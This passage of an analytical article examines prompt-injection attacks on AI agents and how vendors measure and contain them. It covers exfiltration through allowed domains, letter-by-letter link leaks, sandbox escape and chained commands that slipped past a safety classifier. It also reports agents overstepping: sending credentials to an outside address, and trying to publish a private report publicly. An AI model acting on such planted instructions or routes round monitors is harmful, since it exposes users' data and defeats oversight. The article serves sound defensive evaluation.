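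The improvement still appears to be real. Opus 5 also beat Opus 4.8 by more than a factor of ten in coding and computer use, and by a smaller margin on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government testers and other AI developers. The four tests are unlikely to all be wrong about the direction of the change. The evidence supports the claim that Opus 5 is much harder to hijack than its predecessor, but it doesn't establish that browser agents are now safe from prompt injection.

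### What repeated attempts add

Anthropic reported that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6 when the model was operating a graphical desktop, with extended thinking and no safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios.

The success rate after 200 attempts is much lower than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, because scenarios differ. With a uniform chance, the rate would pass 78.6% at the eighth attempt and be indistinguishable from 100% long before the 200th. If *pᵢ* is the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*, the single-attempt rate is the average of the *pᵢ*, while the rate after *k* attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ. Attacks succeed almost immediately in scenarios with a high *pᵢ*, but may never succeed in those where *pᵢ* is near zero.

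This test appears to have had 14 scenarios, since Anthropic used that number in later cards and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. The attacker failed 200 times in a row in each of the other three. If the chance of success in those three was zero, single attempts in the 11 where it succeeded must have worked about 23% of the time on average.

Some scenarios withstood repeated attempts, but only by this attacker. Given two hundred failures, its chance of success per attempt was probably below 1.5%, and a better attacker might succeed quickly, as happened with Opus 4.5. Users also cannot tell whether their own task resembles one of the resistant scenarios.

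Repeated attempts also help attackers against more robust models. The outside benchmark on which Opus 5 did best has 28 scenarios and uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models. Without safeguards, the attack success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 3.0%, so repeating them gave the attacker most of the benefit that independent attempts would have. A buyer who saw only the 0.2% figure would underestimate the success rate of an attacker with 15 tries by a factor of ten.

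The gap between per-attempt and per-scenario success rates is wider in coding, where an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic could accurately report either that attacks fail more than 99% of the time or that a persistent attacker succeeded in nearly a third of the scenarios.

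Anthropic argues that real attackers have a harder time because they usually can't practise on the exact setting they are attacking, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is good for an attacker targeting one company, but weaker for text planted on a public webpage, where every visit by an agent is another attempt and each user sees at most one. If 10,000 agents read such a page and 0.5% of them follow the planted text, the attacker hijacks 50 agents.

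### The model and the product

In the Opus 4.8 card, 31.5% of attack attempts in the browser succeeded against the model alone, compared with 0.5% against the model with safeguards, the largest gap in the card. The safeguards included probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal representations. The probes scan each page or email for text that looks like an injected instruction. If they find any, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion.

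For Opus 5, Anthropic tested a stronger combination of safeguards called auto mode. It adds a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks the action if they don't match. Attacks on Opus 4.8 with auto mode succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, or one in 1,290.

Anthropic reasons that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently. If each missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But an attacker who can study the product will look for wording that gets past both, so both may well miss the same attacks. Auto mode has had a harder test in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where 720 attempts failed but a later attack worked.

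The relevant figure depends on how a customer uses Claude. Anthropic always runs the probes in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work and the setting for the Opus 5 browser test, so 31.5% overstates the risk there. VentureBeat points out that companies building their own agents through Anthropic's programming interface get the model without the browser safeguards. The 0.5% figure does not apply to those agents because it comes from a test of a different system.

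Safeguards that work well in a browser may also do little elsewhere. In computer use, they lowered the success rate of attack attempts against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%. Within 200 tries, the attacker succeeded in seven of 14 scenarios without the safeguards and eight with them, a difference that Anthropic attributes to chance.

Stricter safeguards would also interrupt more legitimate work. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, the attack success rate in its test rose from 0.03% to 0.08%, but false alarms in real use fell by a factor of 15. That was probably a sensible tradeoff, since people tend to switch off a tool that often raises false alarms.

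False alarms matter more now that Claude asks for approval less often. In the pilot, the user's approval was a main defence. When Anthropic made the extension, by then called Claude in Chrome, available on every paid plan, it let the classifier give much of that approval by allowing actions it judged safe. Users can turn this off. With these protections on, the attack success rate was zero for Opus 5 and 0.3% for another current model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

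Pages for users can leave out the test conditions that system cards give for attack rates. On a help page about using the extension safely, Anthropic states that its current configuration reduces attack success to "less than 0.08%" with Opus 4.8. It attributes this figure to internal testing that combines known effective techniques, which sounds like the automated test that it later retired as too easy. The system card for Opus 4.8 gives 0.5% against the harder attacks, which users would also want to know when deciding whether to give Claude access to their email.

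### What other labs publish

Anthropic reported a 31.5% injection rate for its browser agent, among the highest that any leading lab published in the spring of 2026. VentureBeat argued that Anthropic deserved credit for publishing the figure, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had published nothing comparable for a browser agent.

OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 has one injection result, for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 and the previous model scored 0.998, where higher is better. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, but OpenAI did not present this as a regression. It published more about GPT-5.6 that summer, including the 3.77% average for indirect attacks and the results from its automated attacker. Users still can't determine how the browser agent in particular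 performs from an average over several tests.

Google claims "increased resistance to prompt injections" in its model card for Gemini 3 but gives no absolute rate, as VentureBeat noted in an earlier comparison. Meta reports that LlamaFirewall, a set of protections developers can add to its openly available models, cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on a public benchmark of 97 tasks. That result is useful to someone choosing a filter, but it doesn't measure how well a finished product resists attacks.

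OpenAI's 3.7% and Anthropic's 31.5% can't be used to rank the two companies' agents, because the tests involved different kinds of agent and different attacks, designed by different people. The gap may reflect little more than how hard each company tried to break its own model. If buyers took a lower rate to mean a safer product, labs would have a reason to run easy tests.

The outside benchmark offers the closest comparison between companies, because it puts their models through the same attacks. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best-scoring model from another company, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, so that difference did not favour Claude. But Claude may have had an advantage from training, because Anthropic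 trains its models on attacks from outside red-teamers and the benchmark's attacks came from a red-teaming competition. Anthropic considers the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro not comparable, because that model was one of the competition's targets.

Published attack rates for the same model can differ even on one benchmark. On an older Gray Swan test, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Anthropic later put the 100-attempt figure for the same model at 16.5%. The Decoder's numbers probably came from a version of the benchmark that also included jailbreaks and attacks typed by the user, which Anthropic has since stopped reporting. Anthropic had also corrected some of the grading by then.

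### A flaw that involved no injection

In July 2026 Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but that it never checked whether a click was real. Another extension in the same browser could fake the click, without using hidden text, and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because the theft would then happen without alerting the user.

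An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, which is harder than planting text on a webpage, but people install extensions for small conveniences. Browsers limit what each extension may access. The danger was that an extension with few privileges of its own could use Claude's. This is the "confusable deputy" problem that David C described, except that the deputy was ordinary software rather than a language model.

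No injection rate could have revealed the flaw, because a forged click contains no hostile instructions for the model to obey or resist. Claude receives what looks like a normal request from its user and carries it out correctly, as even a model that resisted every injection would.

The extra safeguards would probably have missed this attack too. The probes look for suspicious text in pages and emails, but the emails in this case could contain none. The classifier checks whether an action matches what the user asked for, but the forged click makes the attacker's request look like the user's. NeuralTrust's attack on Atlas had a similar advantage, because the browser treated the attacker's text as something the user had typed.

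Anthropic's announcement of general availability, which includes results for a model released after the disclosure, discusses prompt injection at length but does not mention the flaw. Finding such a bug takes a conventional review of the extension's code, including how the extension determines whether a command came from the user. Browsers already let software check whether a click came from a person or a script, so this kind of bug is much easier to fix than prompt injection.

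## Claude Cowork: a claim about containment and the gap found in it

On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that reads, edits and creates files in a folder on the user's computer. The research preview was at first available only to Claude Max subscribers, who paid $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic's main security claim about Cowork concerned what Claude could reach rather than how often it would resist an attack.

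### What Anthropic promised

The launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), said that "Claude can't read or edit anything you don't give it explicit access to". It also warned that attackers might try to change Claude's plans through content on the internet. It did not explain how Anthropic enforced the limit on files, or mention any limit on network access.

Those details came out elsewhere. In adocomplete's *Cowork* thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a member of the Cowork team posting as felixrieseberg wrote that Claude's work ran in a "full virtual machine" containing only the folders the user had selected. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, so programs inside it normally can't see the rest of the real computer. Another commenter, marshallofsound, confirmed that the virtual machine could contact only addresses on a permitted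 list, the same one used on Claude's website. Like OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, such a list restricts where data can go, whatever the model does. *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, an outsider's inspection of the software in February, counted 22 permitted domains, including sites where programmers download software packages, and Anthropic's own service.

Anthropic did not promise that this would stop every attack. Its help page recommended keeping sensitive files, such as financial documents, away from Claude and watching for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". A February copy of the page adds that the chance of an attack is "still non-zero" and that users remain responsible for everything Claude does for them. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, thought the warnings were honest but objected to asking people who don't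 program to spot an injection. The advice about financial documents was also in tension with the launch post's suggestion that Claude turn a pile of screenshots into an expense spreadsheet.

### Data leaving through an approved address

Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how files could leave the virtual machine. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property records and gives Claude a document containing hidden instructions. Claude follows the instructions and uploads a loan estimate containing partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's Anthropic account, without the user having to approve anything.

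Anthropic's service was on the permitted list because Cowork can't work without it. But the service also stores files for other Anthropic customers, and an attacker can be a customer. The software guarding the network checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it.

The attack got around the network limit without breaking the promise in the launch post, since Claude read only files the user had given it. Anthropic's help page mentioned that limit as a reason for caution about adding more sites. Some people discussing Cowork on launch day had expected a stricter limit to be enough. One of them, eli, proposed a sandbox that could connect only to Anthropic's official service, which would have left the same gap.

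PromptArmor first carried out its attack on Claude Haiku, a small model, and then extracted files using the more robust Opus 4.5 in a different scenario. It did not report how many attempts either attack took, so its finding does not show how often such an attack would succeed, but one success is enough to show a gap in a structural limit.

### A warning eleven weeks earlier

Anthropic already knew about the weakness. Johann Rehberger had reported it on 25 October 2025, 79 days before Cowork's launch, after finding it in the tool that runs code on Claude's website. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains that he read Anthropic's published list of approved domains and stopped at the first entry, Anthropic's own service. Claude often refused his hidden instructions, but he eventually found a version that worked.

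Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the flaw a model safety issue. Rehberger replied in his post, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic did not tell him that such flaws were in scope until after he had published. In his post, Rehberger dates the reversal to 30 October and attributes the original decision to a "process hiccup".

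The classification mattered because it affected the choice of remedy. If the problem is the model's behaviour, the natural response is to train the model to refuse more often. Rehberger thought the problem was a faulty network rule, and suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had not made that change when it launched Cowork with the same list of addresses.

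On 16 January, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic had at first responded to PromptArmor's report by emphasising the user's responsibility to monitor Claude. Anthropic also confirmed that it planned to update the virtual machine. The eventual fix was close to what Rehberger had suggested. A program inside the machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own credential, so an attacker's credential no longer works.

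Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes this repair without giving the date users got it, so Anthropic made the change sometime between mid-January and May.

Anthropic's account describes the leak as a "risk we missed" and credits an outside disclosure, but it leaves out the October report. Anthropic may have overlooked the risk when it drew up the list, but by the time it launched the product in January, a researcher had already described the weakness to it and suggested a remedy.

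The same route existed in ordinary Claude chat, where Oasis Security combined it with two other flaws. VPNCentral's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reports that Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let an attacker insert hidden instructions, but was still working on the others when Oasis published its findings.

### Similar gaps in two other rules

Microsoft made a comparable mistake with Copilot Cowork, its own office agent, which works with the user's Microsoft permissions. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes the exfiltration to the automatic approval of email and Teams messages.

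An email to the user's own inbox could leak data through its images when the user opened it. Such an email seems harmless because the recipient already has access to everything in it, and Microsoft's rule was based only on who would receive the message. The leaked data could be a download link instead of a file's contents. Willison explained that Microsoft's OneDrive storage can create links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtained one could fetch the file later.

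Anthropic's rule limiting which addresses Claude's web-reading tool could open was more carefully designed. Its weak point was the exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. Ayush Paul used this exception in the attack that became public in July 2026.

Paul gave his site a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by opening the matching links in order. Claude never composed an address itself, but each choice among the 26 links conveyed log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, so ten choices could spell a ten-letter name.

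Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the tool follow links found on the pages it reads. That closes the route completely but makes the tool less useful for exploring a website. Willison reported that Anthropic did not pay Paul a bounty because it said it already knew of the problem. Outsiders can't check that statement, but if it is true, Anthropic knew of an exception that undermined the rule while people were still relying on it.

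### What rules offer that rates do not

In each of these cases, an outsider could identify the faulty assumption and the company could, in principle, replace it. Anthropic can test the Cowork repair by sending a request with someone else's credential and checking that the software rejects it. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the hidden instructions are. There is no equivalent test for training a model to resist injections, because an attacker may use wording that nobody has tried.

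PromptArmor reported that its Copilot Cowork attack had a high success rate against leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic reports that on a Gray Swan benchmark, single attacks on the same model succeed about 0.1% of the time, and that the rate rises to between 5% and 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These results are compatible because the benchmark averages over many attacks, while PromptArmor needed only one that worked in a product with an open route for data to leave.

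Anthropic found a starker example in an internal exercise in February 2026, when one of its researchers tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a set of ordinary-looking instructions, including one to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. Its defences against injection check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have prevented the theft.

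After the Cowork leak, Anthropic began treating each entry on its list of approved domains as permission to use every function available there, rather than as a safe destination. This standard is much more demanding, because someone reviewing the 22 domains has to know what each site allows visitors to do, including features its owner adds later. Rehberger had warned in October that other approved domains might permit similar leaks.

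A well-chosen rule can also fail because the software enforcing it has a bug. In July 2026 researchers at Accomplish AI found a way for Claude to escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac and read files elsewhere on the computer, including login keys and cloud credentials. OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) puts the number of users exposed before Anthropic addressed the flaw at around 500,000, though the OECD labels this summary as AI-generated. Unlike PromptArmor's attack, this one contradicted the launch promise that Claude could not read anything without explicit access.

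### Documentation that outsiders can check

Rehberger found the weakness by reading a list Anthropic had published. For Cowork, outsiders had to piece together forum comments and take the app apart to learn what protected them. Willison has often complained that sandboxing products are rarely documented well enough for him to know how far to trust them, but he called Anthropic's May account of its containment methods "fantastic".

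Anthropic's account is unusually specific. Anthropic names the virtualization software it uses on each operating system and explains which protections would survive if Claude gained full control inside the virtual machine. Two of the six main protections would survive, because the software that enforces them runs outside the virtual machine's operating system. The repair to the network rule is inside the virtual machine, so a tester might reasonably ask whether it would hold if Claude gained that control.

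The account also describes design changes that users could easily have missed. At launch, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lists one advantage of this design as the fact that nothing outside the machine had the authority to grant the agent an exception. Anthropic later moved the part that runs the conversation and decides what to do next onto the user's computer, because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. The code that Claude writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

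Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact. It also says, in an architecture overview, that the agent now reads and writes files in connected folders from outside the virtual machine, subject to a permission system in the app. So part of the promise about file access now depends on that permission system. The system may be perfectly adequate, but it is a different mechanism that could have its own bugs, and outsiders know to test it because Anthropic described it.

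Anthropic published this account more than four months after the launch, and parts of it soon went out of date. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on individual subscriptions have run on Anthropic's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Claude still reaches connected folders through the desktop app, but those servers now process any local file it opens.

This help page describes the limits of isolation more clearly than the launch post did. It says that isolation restricts where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". The restrictions on network access do not cover web search, the web-reading tool or Claude in Chrome. Claude can also open, change or delete files outside the connected folders if the user lets it operate the computer's screen. Anthropic still advises users to keep financial documents away from Claude and to watch for suspicious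 actions.

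## Claude Code's auto mode: no successes in 720 attempts, then a working attack

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's own computer. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow each action. Cowork, by contrast, uses a virtual machine to limit what Claude can reach.

### A classifier in place of the user

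Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026. The next day, it explained in an engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that users accepted 93% of permission requests and that, over time, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users who wanted fewer interruptions could set up a sandbox, which takes work to maintain, or turn off every check with `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic intended auto mode as an option between approving each request and turning off every check.

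In one of the post's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a codebase. Claude can read and search files without a check because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without a check because the user can undo those edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

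The classifier first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If the verdict is to block, it reasons about the action before giving a second verdict. In the example, Claude tries to delete branches from the shared server, and the classifier should stop it because the user may have meant only the local copies. Claude then looks for a safer way to do the job. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

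The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and webpages Claude has opened. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the outside content because it can carry injected instructions. Anthropic instead screens that content with probes like those in its browser agent. It acknowledged that, as a result, the classifier often can't tell where something came from. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's checker for Codex, by contrast, also reads shortened tool outputs.

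### The March figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, a figure Anthropic called "the honest number".

Seventeen percent of 52 is about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also be more likely to miss.

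Part of the 17% miss rate came from reducing false alarms. The quick first verdict alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second look reduced these false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let more overreaching actions through.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, asking Claude to clean up a proposed code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

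The post described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all checks, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the preview, also recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

An independent test in April produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets or the acceptable risk were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation. More than a third of the actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Of the 160 actions it did check, the classifier let through 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

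Ji and colleagues describe this as a different workload from Anthropic's and do not think it contradicts the 17%. That is fair, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and Anthropic had already described ambiguity about consent as the weakness. Their more useful finding is that an agent can often edit a file to get a result the classifier would have blocked if the agent had used a command. In one group of tasks, Claude edited files when the command it expected was unavailable, so the test environment probably made the problem look more common than it is. The November paper that describes Codex's checker reports a rerun of the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. As its title indicates, checkers make better decisions when the scope of the user's authorisation is explicit.

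### The evidence for making it the default

On 7 August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) reported the change in *PSA* on the day it took effect. Anthropic wrote that auto mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested.

Its best evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom a research vendor recruited for what they knew only as a coding study. They approved or refused Claude's requests in a test environment. Once per session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

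The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers with their own work at stake, so 13.6% probably understates how often real users would notice. But even at four times that rate, real users would catch only 54%. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if people tire of reading them.

Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion. By August, users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, so they apparently do read some things. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off, so in many cases auto mode replaced a setup with no review at all.

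The experiment tested only obviously harmful, undisguised commands. The errors Anthropic found in March concerned consent, and an attacker would try to make a harmful command look routine. Even at 89%, auto mode approved 116 clearly dangerous commands.

Anthropic's second comparison of auto mode with human approval used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

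This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Auto mode was still optional, so the people who chose it may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the two modes may trigger flags at different rates. For example, each mode could have had 1,000 sessions, with serious harm in five. If the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 210 auto mode sessions, including the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally dangerous. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to rule it out. The comparison could also make auto mode look more dangerous than it is, because its sessions tend to be longer and give Claude more chances to do damage.

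Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

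Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but the 7% includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements. If the unseen set also started at 12%, its miss rate would have fallen to about 7.8%, with 6% from attacks the old classifier had also missed and 1.8% from new misses. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. However, Apollo had run the unseen attacks against the old classifier too, so it had not revised them to beat the new one. Anthropic warned readers not to take 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, since Apollo had built the attacks to find failures.

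### What zero successes can support

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to run prompt injection tests. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as the theft of sensitive data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

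Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios without permission checks, and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Permission mode | Attack success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three models | No checks | 0.09% | 2 of 2,160 |
| Claude Code, three models | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 2,160 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | No checks | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |
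| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |

The true success rate can be above zero even when no attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 720 attempts against a model, the bound is about 0.4%.

As in Anthropic's browser test, though, repeated runs of one scenario are not independent. Counting each of the 72 scenarios only once raises the bound to about 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the earlier figure and 4%, and closer to 4% if runs of the same scenario nearly always end the same way. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those Trajectory Labs wrote.

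The first two rows of the table matter more for a decision about auto mode. Without any checks, attacks on the same Claude models succeeded in only two of 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. If the checks had no effect, both successes would still have occurred in the unguarded runs about a quarter of the time by chance. The test is good evidence that recent Claude models resist this set of attacks, but it shows very little about what the classifier adds. OpenAI's auto-review mode, which had many more attacks to stop, blocked more than two-thirds of those that would otherwise have succeeded.

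The comparison with Codex is therefore mainly a comparison between models. Anthropic disclosed other complications. OpenAI had released a new version of auto-review the week before the post appeared, and Trajectory Labs had refined its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model. Such attacks might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make Claude's result more impressive. But training on earlier attacks may have taught the newer Claude models to resist similar ones.

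Trajectory Labs built the browser connection that both agents used, and it lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. Anthropic advised readers to treat the results as measuring the underlying model. That advice is sensible, but it fits poorly with a section headed "Auto mode reduces prompt injection risk".

The outside tests by Apollo and Trajectory Labs did not include human reviewers, and Anthropic gave no figure for how often reviewers would have stopped their attacks. The only public evidence for the claim that auto mode matched or beat manual review "on every measure" therefore comes from the paid testers and the flagged sessions, neither of which was a test against an attacker.

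### "Defeating the lethal trifecta"

Anthropic's staff made stronger claims than those in the post. Cat Wu told an audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", and that the risks of prompt injection and data theft were far lower than with an average human reviewer. Thariq Shihipar wrote on Twitter after the launch that the company should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Both remarks appear in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Boris Cherny posted that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen indirect prompt injection attacks to approximately zero, with a chart showing 0.00% for Opus 5. The two decimal places suggest more precision than the test had, since a single success in 720 attempts would have been 0.14%.

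The usual way to defeat Willison's trifecta is to remove the private data, the untrusted content or the means of sending information out. Auto mode leaves all three in place and uses a classifier to try to detect when Claude is about to misuse them. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is "designed to never approve" sending code or secrets to an outside party. That depends on the classifier recognising an action as data theft, and in March it had missed 5.7% of the synthetic examples. Anthropic has since added a check on whether the destination of uploaded code is public or private, which should help.

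The classifier does stop some leaks. In one case at Anthropic that involved no attacker, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to finish the job by publishing the same report on a public code-sharing site, which auto mode blocked.

Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve actions all day. He was less sure that it would stop deliberate attacks, and wrote that he would "love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026 and hoped to be wrong. As an example of an attack that every version of auto mode might miss, he described a malicious software package whose instructions look like an ordinary step in setting up a project. Programmers run such steps constantly, so neither the action nor the request looks unusual.

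### Attacks that got through

Evidence of that kind already existed. Before the August announcement, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of how AI companies promote their products for cyber defence, had published an attack called "Friendly Fire". It targets people who ask an agent to check someone else's code for security problems. Text planted in that code led the agent to run a hostile program on the user's computer without asking for approval. The attack worked on Claude Code in auto mode and on Codex in auto-review mode.

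The models it fooled included Sonnet 5, against which Trajectory Labs later recorded no successful attacks. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified certain files that did not belong to the original project but ran the program anyway. AI Now Institute researchers wrote that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but they gave no success rate. Their result therefore shows that the attack could work on Sonnet 5 in auto mode in early summer, but not how reliably. They also used slightly earlier versions of Claude Code than Trajectory Labs did, so Anthropic might have changed something relevant in between.

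AI Now told both companies about the attack, although neither company's disclosure policy covered it. AI Now's advice was stricter than Willison's. It recommended against giving untrusted material to any agent that can run arbitrary code, and doubted that human approval or a sandbox would be enough protection in critical settings.

On 12 August, two days before the default changed, a second researcher, veganmosfet, reported in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that Claude Code had run untrusted code in six of ten trials. The researcher also called the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode "the hardest prompt injection challenge I have seen".

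The attack that drew the most attention came two weeks later from Johann Rehberger, who had found the earlier weakness in Claude's list of approved network addresses. Writing as wunderwuzzi in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), he presented the attack as a check on the 0.00% figure. The user only asks Claude Code to summarise a webpage, and a series of steps that each look harmless then combine to run the attacker's code on the user's computer.

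Rehberger tried three variants five times each, and each succeeded three or four times (60% to 80%). The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes him calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". The sample is far too small to show whether the true rate is nearer 40% or 90%, but it is large enough to show that the successes were not just luck. If an attack worked only 4% of the time, the upper bound from Trajectory Labs' scenarios, the chance of three successes in five runs would be less than one in a thousand.

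As with PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, a low average success rate doesn't rule out a single attack that works well. If one scenario in a hundred is vulnerable, a random sample of 72 will contain no vulnerable scenarios nearly half the time (0.99⁷² ≈ 0.485). An attacker doesn't have to sample at random and can keep looking until something works.

The classifier's design may have made Rehberger's task easier. It never receives what Claude downloads, so it evaluates a command without the outside material that makes the command dangerous. Anthropic accepted that limitation to keep injected text from influencing the classifier. The classifier works well when the action itself is suspicious, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, but much less well when the action looks like everyday programming.

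In a few runs, Claude realised something was wrong and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, noted the irony that the classifier had allowed the program to start. He concluded that a sandbox was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract a determined attacker.

He later added a correction from hyperpape, a commenter on the programming forum Lobste.rs, who pointed out that Claude never obeyed a malicious instruction from the website, so this was not prompt injection in the classic sense. Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment" attack. Anthropic's result of zero successful prompt injections therefore still stands on a strict definition. But the attack still runs an attacker's code on the user's computer, and a test restricted to planted instructions would not have included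 it.

### Anthropic's reply

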